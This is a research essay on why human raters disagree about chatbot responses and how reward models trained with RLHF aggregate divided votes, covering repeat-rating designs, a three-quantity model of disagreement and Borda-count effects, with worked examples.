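Human raters did not reverse any result when only they had context. Gemini led GPT-4o by 49% to 40% without context and by 51% to 41% when only the raters had it. When the models had context too, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%. Jamba likewise led Gemma until the models had context. These reversals may show that GPT-4o and Gemma made better use of the added information. That is useful for choosing a model, but it is weak evidence of how raters had read the query without context. The human samples are also small. Gemini's original lead was 40 wins to 33, a gap that chance could easily produce.

 

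Raters' explanations changed as well. GPT-4o sorted them into surface-level reasons, such as style, tone or length, and content-level reasons, such as relevance or correctness. Context reduced the share of surface-level reasons by 5 to 7 percentage points. Some of that shift may come from how the categories were defined. "Context adherence" counted as content, so a rater who liked a bulleted answer because the context asked for bullets could be recorded as giving a content-level reason for a preference about style.

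### Three other explanations for the gain

The context clarified more than the meaning of the query. Follow-up questions could also ask about length, format, tone and level of detail, which Zhang and colleagues would mostly class as response style. If the context asks for a one-paragraph answer, a rater who prefers long answers has a reason to choose the short one. Agreement then rises because raters set aside their own taste, even if they all understood the query from the start.

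*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) shows how strong this effect can be. A group of 20 annotators who judged whether they personally found 200 posts hateful had a kappa of 0.20. A second group, which applied detailed guidelines to the same posts, reached 0.78, while a control group given only a short definition reached 0.15. The detailed guidelines raised agreement by giving annotators a standard to apply in place of their own views.

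Human raters with context, unlike those without it, also had to mark whether each response satisfied each follow-up answer before giving an overall preference. This may have made them read more carefully, or encouraged them to choose the response with more ticks. But checklists don't reliably produce agreement. Raters in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) shared five criteria and agreed on only 47.4% of comparisons, or 65.1% without ties. *CQA-Eval* (2025) found that finer-grained instructions did not consistently bring an LLM judge closer to experts rating clinical answers.

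Malaviya and colleagues report higher human agreement, between 77% and 83%, on examples where one response satisfied more follow-up answers than the other. This is consistent with raters counting satisfied answers, but it doesn't measure the effect of context, since these examples had a clearer winner by design. One version of the paper compares these rates with a no-context baseline of 68.03%, 64.00% and 73.22%. The caption describes the data as human, but the baseline figures are identical to the LLM judges' figures, so the apparent gains of 9 to 15 points are not usable.

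The context was also invented. Human checkers found about 76% of the follow-up questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic, but nobody asked the people who wrote the queries what they meant. This matters less for a test of agreement, because raters only need to interpret a query the same way, even if its writer meant something else. The unimportant questions are a bigger problem, because they give raters more to read without clarifying the query.

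### Why a small gain can hide an ambiguous prompt

Raters may agree on one reading before they see any context. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) describes an item on which 82 of 100 annotators treated technological advancement as implying advancement in electronics, although other kinds of technology exist. On such an item, context that confirms the popular reading would barely raise agreement, and context that specifies the less popular one might reverse the majority without changing the level of agreement much.

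Extra context can also make the task harder. In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) varied how much of a conversation raters saw before judging a system's reply. Seeing the whole conversation improved relevance ratings but made usefulness ratings more ambiguous. Raters who saw only the user's first message were about as consistent as those who saw the whole conversation, with much less effort.

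An experiment in *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) provides weak evidence in the same direction. Six graduate students compared answers to coding problems on behalf of a described user, such as a beginner or an advanced developer. They agreed 94.4% of the time when the prompt was the original benchmark problem, but only 40.0% when a model had rewritten it to include that user's needs. The rewritten prompts led to longer responses, and several students admitted to skimming. Itzhak and colleagues consider the 40.0% inconclusive because it is based on very few examples. The students also saw the user's description in both conditions, so the experiment is not a replication of Malaviya and colleagues' test.

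### A cleaner version of the test

An auditor can test how raters' reading of a prompt affects their choices by changing only the information that determines the reading. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a position paper on sentence inference, proposes detecting an ambiguity first and then writing a separate version for each reading. For preference data, an auditor can add one sentence to the prompt to specify the reading and keep the two responses fixed. One group of raters sees the original PostgreSQL prompt, another is told that the user wants role play, and a third is told that the user wants to practise commands. No group gets a checklist or any preference about length or format.

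The auditor should then compare the winners as well as the levels of agreement. If the role-play group prefers the self-description and the practice group prefers the terminal, the reading affects which response raters prefer, even if the group with the bare prompt agreed. If both groups given context split in the same way as the group with the bare prompt, taste or error is a better explanation. Raters should also state which reading they used, because the auditor can't assume that they apply whatever appears on the screen. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports that annotators using a standard procedure relied more on their own criteria as the work went on.

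An auditor would need a larger sample than Malaviya and colleagues used for human raters. With their measure of agreement and three raters per example, the auditor would need a little over 400 examples in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gain in agreement. Using the same examples in every group and choosing prompts that coders have already marked as ambiguous should each reduce that number.

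## Separating different readings from unstable ratings

If votes stay split after raters learn what the user meant, the raters could have firm but different tastes, or they could be guessing. Suppose 60% choose response A and 40% choose B. Six raters in ten might always choose A while the other four always choose B, or every rater might choose A with probability 0.6 each time the pair comes up. If each rater labels the pair only once, both cases produce the same data, and collecting more labels of this kind only makes the 60% estimate more precise.

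Having each rater label the same comparison twice distinguishes the two populations. In the first, everyone repeats their choice, so self-agreement is 100%. In the second, a rater chooses A twice with probability 0.36 and B twice with probability 0.16, so self-agreement is 52%. Two different raters agree 52% of the time in either population.

### What one label per rater leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, which is that some raters have no preference but the interface makes them choose. They code a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1, and anything else as 0. The zero covers ties, refusals and responses that the rater can't compare. Each rater has a type $Z$, which stands for any lasting trait that affects the choice. A rater of that type gives answers that average $m(Z)$, and makes no real choice with probability $a(Z)$.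 Three quantities then describe a preference pair:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[m(Z)], \qquad \tau = \mathrm{Var}(m(Z)), \qquad \alpha = \mathbb{E}[a(Z)]$$

$\mu$ is the overall direction of preference, $\tau$ is persistent disagreement between raters, and $\alpha$ is the share of responses that are not a choice between the two.

For a 60/40 split, $\mu$ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In the population with two fixed camps, $m$ is always +1 or −1, so $\tau$ is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. In the population of identical raters, $m$ is 0.2 for everyone and $\tau$ is 0. Nobody is undecided in either population, so $\alpha$ is 0. In a third population, each rater could prefer A on 20% of occasions and have no preference on the rest, when they toss a coin. A then gets 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, which is again 60%. Here $\tau$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.8.

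Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous two-way labels, meaning labels with no link between one rater's answers, determine $\mu$ and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

With a 60/40 split, $\alpha$ could be anything from 0 to 0.8, and $\tau$ anything from 0 to 0.96 − $\alpha$.

The first half of the proof rules out values beyond these limits. If a rater makes no choice with probability $a$, their average answer $m$ is at most $1 - a$ from zero, and averaging this over raters gives the first limit. Since $m$ lies between −1 and 1, $m^2$ is never larger than $|m|$, so the average of $m^2$ is at most $1 - \alpha$. Subtracting $\mu^2$ from that average gives the variance, and therefore the second limit.

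The other half of the proof constructs a population for every point within the limits. If all raters are identical, $\tau$ is 0. If some always choose A, some always choose B and the rest never have a preference, $\tau$ reaches its maximum. Mixing these two populations in different proportions gives every value in between. All of these populations have the same $\mu$, so they produce the same labels, and no statistical method can tell them apart from those labels.

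These results assume that raters' types are stable, that a rater's repeated answers are independent given the type, and that raters with no preference are equally likely to choose either response. If undecided raters instead tend to pick the longer response, and the auditor doesn't know how strongly, two-way labels no longer determine even $\mu$. A 60/40 split could then come from a panel in which nobody has a preference but 60% of the choices fall on the longer response.

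### What repeated labels and an abstain option add

Under the same assumptions, repeated labels reveal persistent disagreement through a simple identity:

$$P(\text{two raters disagree}) - P(\text{one rater disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

A rater's two answers share only the rater's type, so any extra agreement between them must come from stable differences among raters. With two fixed camps, the left side is 0.48 − 0 = 0.48, and $\tau$ is 0.96. With identical raters, the left side is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

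Repeat ratings can't identify the raters who toss coins, because those raters also agree with themselves 52% of the time. An abstain option can, since they would use it on 80% of occasions. But an abstain option alone would not separate the two fixed camps from the identical raters, because neither group would use it. An auditor who wants all three quantities needs both repeat ratings and an abstain option.

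Real raters can break the assumptions. A rater who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes $\tau$ look too large. The abstain option works only if raters use it exactly when they would otherwise have chosen arbitrarily. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which adding "I don't know" dramatically changed the pattern of answers. A single abstain button also combines different reasons for abstaining. For an ambiguous prompt, "I can't tell what the user wants" is far more informative than "these are equally good", so it should have its own button.

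Sample size is a bigger obstacle. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many labels guarantee a correct classification of $\tau$ and $\alpha$ as high or low. For one pair, with both quantities at least 0.2 from the cut-off and 95% confidence, their formulas give about 3,800 repeated labels, 15,300 single labels and 240 labels with an abstain option. These are worst-case guarantees, and their simulations did well with far fewer labels. But the simulated raters followed the model exactly, and even the simulations used 512 single labels per pair. An auditor with five or ten raters cannot usefully estimate $\tau$ for one prompt. Because the identity also holds for averages, the auditor can instead pool many pairs and estimate average persistent disagreement, for example across all the prompts that coders marked as ambiguous.

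### How often people change their choice

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated only 68.0% of their choices after three days. They were judging responses to prompts from their own ChatGPT histories, so none of them had to guess what someone else wanted. Some of the changes may be small, because the scale included "about the same" and a move to a tie counted as a change.

People repeated 34 of 46 choices (73.9%) that they had first marked as much better, and 17 of 29 (58.6%) that they had marked as slightly better. This gap could be chance in such a small sample, though it makes sense that weak preferences are less stable. The overall repeat rate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 77%, and would probably be wider if it accounted for only ten people having made the choices.

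A rater who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time agrees with themselves 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two such raters with the same favourite also agree with each other 68% of the time. The 65% agreement between raters that Pitis and colleagues describe as typical could therefore arise with almost no persistent disagreement. The two figures come from different people and tasks, so this is a possibility to test and not an estimate.

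### Raters who may have no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings express no preference. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. People without an opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. Their other two categories are genuine preferences and measurement artifacts, such as ratings from someone who misunderstood the task.

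Researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, and found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

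These 44 cases cannot show how common instability is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. More broadly, they found that 136 of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM (20%) were inconsistent, but only 65 of the 136 involved identical responses, and a person can reasonably give different scores to different responses. The rate is 55% in an appendix that counts many more pairs, so it depends heavily on which pairs are included.

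A rater who picks A 75% of the time may have a weak preference for A, which a reward model can learn from using standard methods. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but argue that the same pattern can appear when a rater has no preference, or reacts to the wording or the order of the responses. They also report that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, which suggests that inattention doesn't fully explain them.

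Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They measured consistency by comparing how much each rater's scores varied across different prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, with the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. They did not use repeated ratings. A rater who carefully separates mild prompts from severe ones can therefore look inconsistent, while one who scores everything on the theme near 100 looks consistent. This may partly explain why the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher.

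The flips occurred in simulated panels of five raters. Drawing panels from the more consistent half of raters instead of all raters changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and drawing them from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Two halves chosen at random would probably also differ on some close prompts, and testing such halves would show how many flips to expect by chance. The 18.6% is good evidence that the choice of raters affects the labels, but weak evidence that the removed raters would have contradicted themselves.

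Retesting also doesn't reveal when raters interpret a criterion differently, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and all three will pass the retest if each applies the same meaning every time. The two PostgreSQL raters would pass for the same reason.

### Signs of indecision while reading

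*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studied how raters reach a decision by blurring the text on the screen, so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three raters per pair. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25).

Raters who agreed with each other went back to re-read a section more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two responses more often. Raters who disagreed also read a little more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Raters often skipped the ends of responses, but this doesn't seem to explain the disagreements, because both groups covered almost the same share of the words.

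Moving back and forth suggests indecision, so it might help an auditor choose which pairs to repeat. PreferRead has no repeated ratings to check this, and it does not record how raters interpreted the prompt. Two people rating the PostgreSQL prompt may both decide quickly and still disagree if one thinks only of role play and the other only of practice. De Langis and colleagues found associations between reading and agreement, but these cannot establish why raters disagreed on a particular pair.

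### A design that separates reading, taste and instability

Persistent disagreement may still be a matter of taste. $\tau$ includes every stable difference between raters, and Saravanan and colleagues note that it can reflect either lasting values or different interpretations of the task. People who like different kinds of nonsense verse may repeat their choices just as reliably as the PostgreSQL raters. Saravanan and colleagues' decision rule is to personalise when $\tau$ is high and few raters abstain. Personalising suits a difference in taste, but it would be a mistake for the PostgreSQL prompt if its author wanted one particular thing.

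Unstable ratings are ambiguous too. A rater might read a prompt one way on Monday and another way on Thursday, and choose the right response for each reading. In a retest, this rater looks the same as someone who guesses. An auditor therefore needs to know the reading behind each choice, and can find out in three stages:

1. **First rating.** Raters see the original prompt and choose a response. They then write, in their own words, what they think the user wanted. Asking after the choice, without a list of options, avoids suggesting a reading that they had not considered.
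2. **Repeat.** The same raters judge the same pair in a later session, with the responses in swapped positions and their earlier answers hidden. They write down their reading again.
3. **Stated reading.** The same raters judge the pair once for each plausible reading, with one sentence added to the prompt. The sentence should give the user's purpose ("I want to practise typing database commands") and not describe the winning response.

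Coders should group the written readings without seeing the raters' choices. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat and, where possible, showing the repeat in a separate session. To estimate each rater's consistency, they recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. For research, they suggest waiting one to two weeks before the repeat.

The table uses **invented numbers** to show how the results might look for four pairs with ten raters each. Votes for response A come first. For the PostgreSQL prompt, A is the simulated terminal. For "What is a transformer?", A explains the electrical device and B explains the type of AI model.

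| Prompt | First vote | Same choice on repeat | Readings written down | Vote under stated readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretend you are a postgresql server. | 6–4 | 9 of 10 | Practice 6, role play 4 | Practice 9–1, role play 1–9 |
| Refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 6–4 | 9 of 10 | All the same | 6–4, same people on each side |
| Thanks, that helps. | 6–4 | 5 of 10 | All the same | 5–5 |
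| What is a transformer? | 6–4 | 5 of 10 | Device 6, AI model 4; five raters changed reading on repeat | Device 9–1, AI model 1–9 |

The first votes split 6–4 on all four prompts. Ten raters form 45 possible pairs, and 24 of those pairs (53%) disagree in a 6–4 split. On the PostgreSQL prompt, 10% of raters disagreed with themselves. Subtracting this from 53% leaves 43 percentage points, and doubling that gives an estimate of about 0.87 for $\tau$. The estimate for the recipe prompt is the same. On the other two prompts, half the raters disagreed with themselves, so the estimate is only about 0.07.

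The repeats therefore group the PostgreSQL prompt with the recipe as stable, and "What is a transformer?" with "Thanks, that helps" as unstable. The raters' stated readings group them differently. The PostgreSQL raters had different but stable readings, and nearly all of them chose the same response once they knew the user's purpose. The recipe raters understood the request in the same way and kept their own preferences, which suggests they differed in taste. The raters who compared the two replies to "Thanks, that helps" seem to have had no stable preference. The transformer raters were unstable because their readings changed, so an auditor who discarded that pair after the repeat would have lost a clearly ambiguous prompt.

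The third stage checks the written readings, because people may invent a reading to justify a choice they made on other grounds. If the readings match the first votes but stating a reading doesn't change anyone's choice, the raters probably came up with their readings after choosing. If a few raters still disagree under a stated reading, the auditor can repeat that judgement as well. Raters who stay in the minority have a different taste or make the same error each time, and those who change their choice were probably inconsistent.

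With only ten raters, chance could easily produce the difference between 9 of 10 and 5 of 10 repeated choices. The auditor should therefore draw conclusions about groups of prompts and treat the result for any single pair as a reason to investigate further. The full design takes 40 judgements for a pair with two readings and ten raters. At 50 cents per judgement, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' cost example, each pair costs $20 and 100 pairs cost $2,000. A developer could afford this for a sample of diverging preferences, but not for a whole dataset.

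## What a reward model learns when raters read the prompt differently

Few developers will pay for repeat ratings on a whole dataset, so most disputed pairs go into training without a record of why the raters disagreed. The reward model still has to give each response a single score. For an ambiguous prompt, that score depends partly on how many raters interpret the prompt each way. It also depends on seemingly minor choices about recording the data, such as whether the developer keeps every vote or only the majority's.

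### The score gap for a divided prompt

Take the prompt "Explain the rules of football". One response explains the American game and the other explains soccer. Suppose 60% of raters read "football" as the American game, 40% read it as soccer, and everyone picks the response that fits their reading. Let $d$ be the American response's score minus the soccer response's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average training penalty per vote is

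$$L(d) = -0.6\,\ln \sigma(d) - 0.4\,\ln \sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$. The penalty is lowest where the slope is zero, which means $\sigma(d) = 0.6$ and therefore $d = \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

This small gap doesn't describe anybody's opinion, since each rater thinks that one response is right and the other is useless.

Majority voting widens the gap. If three raters judge each prompt independently, all three choose the American response with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so it wins 64.8% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority labels of many prompts like this one would learn a gap of ln(0.648/0.352), or about 0.61. With five raters per prompt, the American response wins 68.3% of the time and the gap is 0.77. With 25 raters, the figures are 84.6% and 1.7. Adding raters here makes the reward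 model more confident in an answer that 40% of people didn't want, even though more raters usually make a dataset more reliable. If the developer instead treats every vote as a separate training example, the gap stays at 0.41 regardless of the number of raters.

RLHF can then turn a small gap into a nearly fixed choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an idealised version of this training. The trained model's odds of giving one response over another are the starting model's odds multiplied by $e^{\beta d}$, where $d$ is the gap between the two responses' scores and $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the starting model explains each game half the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 0.41, the trained model explains the American game 60% of the time, just as the raters would. With $\beta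 = 5$, it does so 88% of the time, or 95% if the gap came from three-person majorities.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects raters' judgements but is not an input to the reward model. Its examples include who the rater is, which objective the rater was told to apply, and random lapses of judgement. A rater's interpretation of the prompt also fits this definition.

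"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that, when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count. This voting rule scores each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives when a randomly chosen rater compares them.

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give extends the calculation for two responses. Write $r_y$ for the score of response $y$. Setting the slope of the training penalty to zero for every response gives

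$$\sum_{z} \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \sum_{z} P(y \succ z)$$

where both sums run over the other responses $z$. The left side adds up the wins that the scores predict for $y$, and the right side adds up the wins that raters give it. The scores may be wrong about individual pairs, but each response's predicted average must match its real one. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted average, so sorting by score gives the same order as sorting by Borda count.

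### A response that covers both games

Suppose a third response briefly explains both games and is worth 0.8 to everyone, while a response about one game is worth 1 to people who meant that game and 0 to everyone else. Raters who meant the American game rank the American response first, the combined response second and the soccer response last. Raters who meant soccer have the opposite order.

The American response beats each of the others with 60% of the votes, so its Borda count is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. The combined response gets 40% against the American one and 60% against the soccer one, which averages 0.5. The soccer response gets 40% against each of the others, which averages 0.4. A response's average value is the sum of its worth under each reading, weighted by the share of raters with that reading. For the American response, this is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

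| Response | Borda count | Best-fitting score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| American game only | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Both games | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Soccer only | 0.4 | −0.27 | 0.4 |

The reward model ranks the American response first, although the combined response is worth more on average. The same thing can happen at splits other than 60/40. If a share $p$ of raters mean the American game, the American response has a Borda count of $p$ and the combined response always has 0.5. The American response therefore ranks first whenever $p$ is above 50%, but its average value is higher only when $p$ is above 80%. When $p$ is between 50% and 80%, the reward model gives the top rank to a response that is worth less on average and worth nothing to a sizeable minority of raters.

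Fitting the votes better can't fix this, because they don't contain the necessary information. Every rater would vote the same way whether the combined response was worth 0.99 to everyone or only 0.01. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from data that record only which response won, but that least-squares regression on raters' numerical scores does recover the average. A dataset like HelpSteer2, in which raters score each response separately, therefore has an advantage for ambiguous prompts if raters use the scale in a similar way. Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" also help, because they indicate the size of a preference. In this example, the American readers would lose only 0.2 by accepting the combined response, while the soccer readers would gain 0.8.

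*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people in Malaysia judge chatbot responses, includes a real prompt with this structure, which asks for the year of Malaysia's independence. The answer is 1957 if the question is about the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 if it is about Malaysia, which Malaya formed that year with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A response that gives both dates takes either kind of reader only a few more seconds to read. But a reward model that follows the Borda count will prefer a response with only the date most raters had in mind, if those raters even slightly prefer the shorter answer.

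Chua and colleagues let participants accept as many responses as they liked instead of choosing a winner. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts at least two responses won majority acceptance. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce the same outcome on about 80% of prompts, so the result is weaker evidence of competing readings than it seems. It does show that recording only a winner would miss many other responses that participants accept.

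### Other responses can change the winner

A response's Borda count depends on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose the language model also produces a hurried explanation of both games, worth 0.5 to everyone. Every rater prefers the careful combined response to the hurried one, so the careful one now averages (0.4 + 0.6 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. The American response gets 60% of the votes against the hurried one, so its average stays at 0.6. Adding the hurried response therefore moves the careful one into first place, even though no rater's reading or taste has changed.

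Majority voting can return the American response to first place. With three raters per pair, it wins each of its comparisons 64.8% of the time, just short of 67%. With five raters, it wins 68.3% and comes first again. Halpern and colleagues note that taking majorities before training replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. The American response wins all of its head-to-head contests, so it comes first under that rule.

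Language models often word the same answer in many ways, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions can also affect what a reward model learns about all the responses. For an ambiguous prompt, the scores can therefore depend on how often the language model happened to write about each game when the developer collected the data.

### How far the theorem applies

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, with every pair of responses equally likely to appear. They let the reward model give each response any score, and they add a small penalty on large scores so that exactly one best solution exists. Halpern and colleagues allow some responses to appear more often than others, so the common ones count more in the average.

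Real training is far from the theorem's setting. Public datasets often have only two responses to a prompt, in which case the Borda count is just each response's share of the vote. If each response covers only one game, the votes on that prompt give no information about a combined response, and its score depends on what the reward model has learned from other prompts. Training also can't set each score independently, because changing one score changes the scores of similar text. The theorem is best read as a description of what the training objective rewards, not as a forecast for any particular prompt.

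The theory helps explain why ambiguity can do more damage than carelessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and average value give the same ranking if hidden context acts like random noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses. Careless clicks may come close to that. Different readings of the prompt don't resemble such noise, because the reading that makes the American response valuable makes the soccer response worthless and leaves the combined response unaffected. More data will average out careless clicks but won't change the football ranking.

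Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models on Anthropic's public dataset, where the hidden context is known. Raters chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the reward model's input doesn't include which question they were answering. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful response to a safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, and one trained only on the harmlessness half did so for 3.7%. The model trained on both halves did so for 25.1%, a compromise that neither set of raters had asked for. Developers can look up which question each rater in this dataset was answering, but the same kind of mixture can arise with no record of it if raters interpret their instructions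 differently, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note.

### Reward models on disputed pairs

A reward model that represented disagreement well would give the two responses in a pair similar scores when raters disagree and widely different scores when they agree. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models based on Meta's 2024 model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained one version on combined labels and another on every rater's label. For each held-out pair, they recorded the probability the reward model assigned to its higher-scored response, where 0.5 means no preference.

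| Type of pair | MultiPref, combined labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, combined labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters call a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preference | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

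On MultiPref, the model trained on combined labels was slightly more confident about disputed pairs than about agreed ones. Its average confidence of 0.798 on disputed pairs is clearly too high, because at most three of the four raters, or 75%, can favor the same response when they disagree. Some pairs that split three to one may have more than 75% support in the wider population, but many other disputed pairs split evenly.

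Training on all the labels lowered the reward model's confidence on disputed pairs to 0.663, which is reasonable for a mixture of even and three-to-one splits. But its confidence on agreed pairs also fell, to 0.669, when it should have stayed high. The extra labels didn't help the model distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

The pattern is weaker on HelpSteer2. With all labels, confidence was slightly lower on disputed pairs (0.678) than on agreed ones (0.718). Zhang and colleagues also trained models on HelpSteer2 to predict the raters' 1-to-5 scores directly. With all labels, those models' predicted scores for the two responses differed by 0.573 on disputed pairs and 0.676 on agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reward models treat the two kinds of pair alike fits MultiPref better than HelpSteer2.

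This is consistent with the football calculation, where the reward model learned exactly the right gap from a 60/40 vote because it was trained on the votes for that prompt. For a new prompt, it has to predict disagreement from the text alone, and roughly 10,000 training pairs may not be enough to learn how. The reward models did narrow their gaps when most raters called a tie, perhaps because similarity between two responses is easier to detect than a second meaning in the prompt.

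How Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs may also have widened the score gaps in disputed ones. They excluded pairs with only slight preferences from the disputed set but not from the agreed set. The responses in disputed pairs may therefore differ more, which would tend to push their scores further apart.

Larger reward models did no better. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between a model's scores for two responses could identify strongly disputed MultiPref pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random disputed pair above a random undisputed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork scored 0.494 and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron scored 0.400, so Nemotron's gaps tended to be wider on the disputed pairs. Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better than guessing.

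These figures can't show how reward models treat ambiguous prompts. If the usual fifth of disputed pairs come from raters reading the prompt differently, that is only around 36 of the 178 disputed pairs in the MultiPref test set. The averages combine these pairs with all other kinds of dispute.

### LLM judges usually pick a winner

Zhang and colleagues also gave the test pairs to an LLM judge that could call a tie. On MultiPref, it declared a winner for 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. With samples of this size, the true difference could be around ten percentage points in either direction. On HelpSteer2, the judge declared a winner less often for disputed pairs (57.3%) than for agreed ones (64.6%), but chance could explain that difference too. The data do rule out a judge that usually calls a tie when people disagree.

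A tie isn't quite the right verdict for an ambiguous prompt. For the football prompt, the correct verdict is that each response is best for some users, but the judge doesn't have that option. If it calls a tie, the record is the same as for two equally good explanations of soccer.

A newer judge can declare even fewer ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of responses. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 67% of pairs tied. When it compared the two responses side by side, it almost always picked one, even though it could choose "tie". A developer could therefore get quite different tie rates from the same judge by changing the format. The pairs weren't sorted by human disagreement, so this doesn't show how GPT-5 handles disputed prompts.

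### Errors where several answers are acceptable

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a reward model's probabilities match the way a population would vote. For 25 response pairs from each of six datasets, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The researchers compared the average estimates with the predictions of a small Open Assistant reward model built on the DeBERTa-v3 language model.

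The correlation was 0.802 for the 44 pairs whose prompt had one correct answer and 0.572 for the 106 whose prompt allowed several. Part of the difference is probably because the expected vote on a prompt with one correct answer is often close to 10–0 or 0–10, so a reward model can get a high correlation mainly by picking the right side. Votes on open questions are closer to even, which leaves less variation to predict. The average error mostly avoids this problem, and it was also larger for prompts with several acceptable answers, at 26 percentage points compared with 16.

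The mix of datasets also matters. The correlations were 0.835 and 0.691 on the four datasets the reward model had trained on. With about 100 pairs, this difference could be due to chance. The difference was much larger on the other two datasets (0.694 and 0.251), but only ten of those pairs had a single correct answer.

Padmakumar and colleagues' category also includes prompts that aren't ambiguous. Their example of a prompt with several correct answers is "What's the best season of the year?", which everyone understands and answers according to taste. The "population" is three annotators' guess about how ten other people would vote. If all three took "football" to mean soccer, they might predict a 10–0 vote where real users would split.

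*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) appears to address ambiguity directly. It tested an Open Assistant reward model of the same family on Anthropic's 160,800 pairs, which were part of the model's training data. In 26% of pairs, the model scored the response the human had rejected higher than the one the human had chosen. The paper reports that these failures often arise from "ambiguous entries".

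*SEAL* uses the term for pairs whose two responses are hard to tell apart or whose labels may be noisy. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each response as helpful or harmless, and gave both responses the same labels in 73% of pairs. *SEAL* didn't check whether any prompt had two readings, so its results are evidence about similar responses and unreliable labels.

The 26% isn't necessarily a fault, either. A reward model that learned the football prompt perfectly would rank the American response first and so contradict the 40% of votes that went to soccer. Where raters disagree, some conflict with the labels is unavoidable. When GPT-4 Turbo chose one response over the other, its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training on Anthropic's data, but on only 34% of the pairs it had ranked wrongly both times. Some of the labels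 on those wrongly ranked pairs may be mistakes, and others may come from raters who read the request in a less common way, but nobody can tell which are which with only one label per pair.

### Tests from 2026

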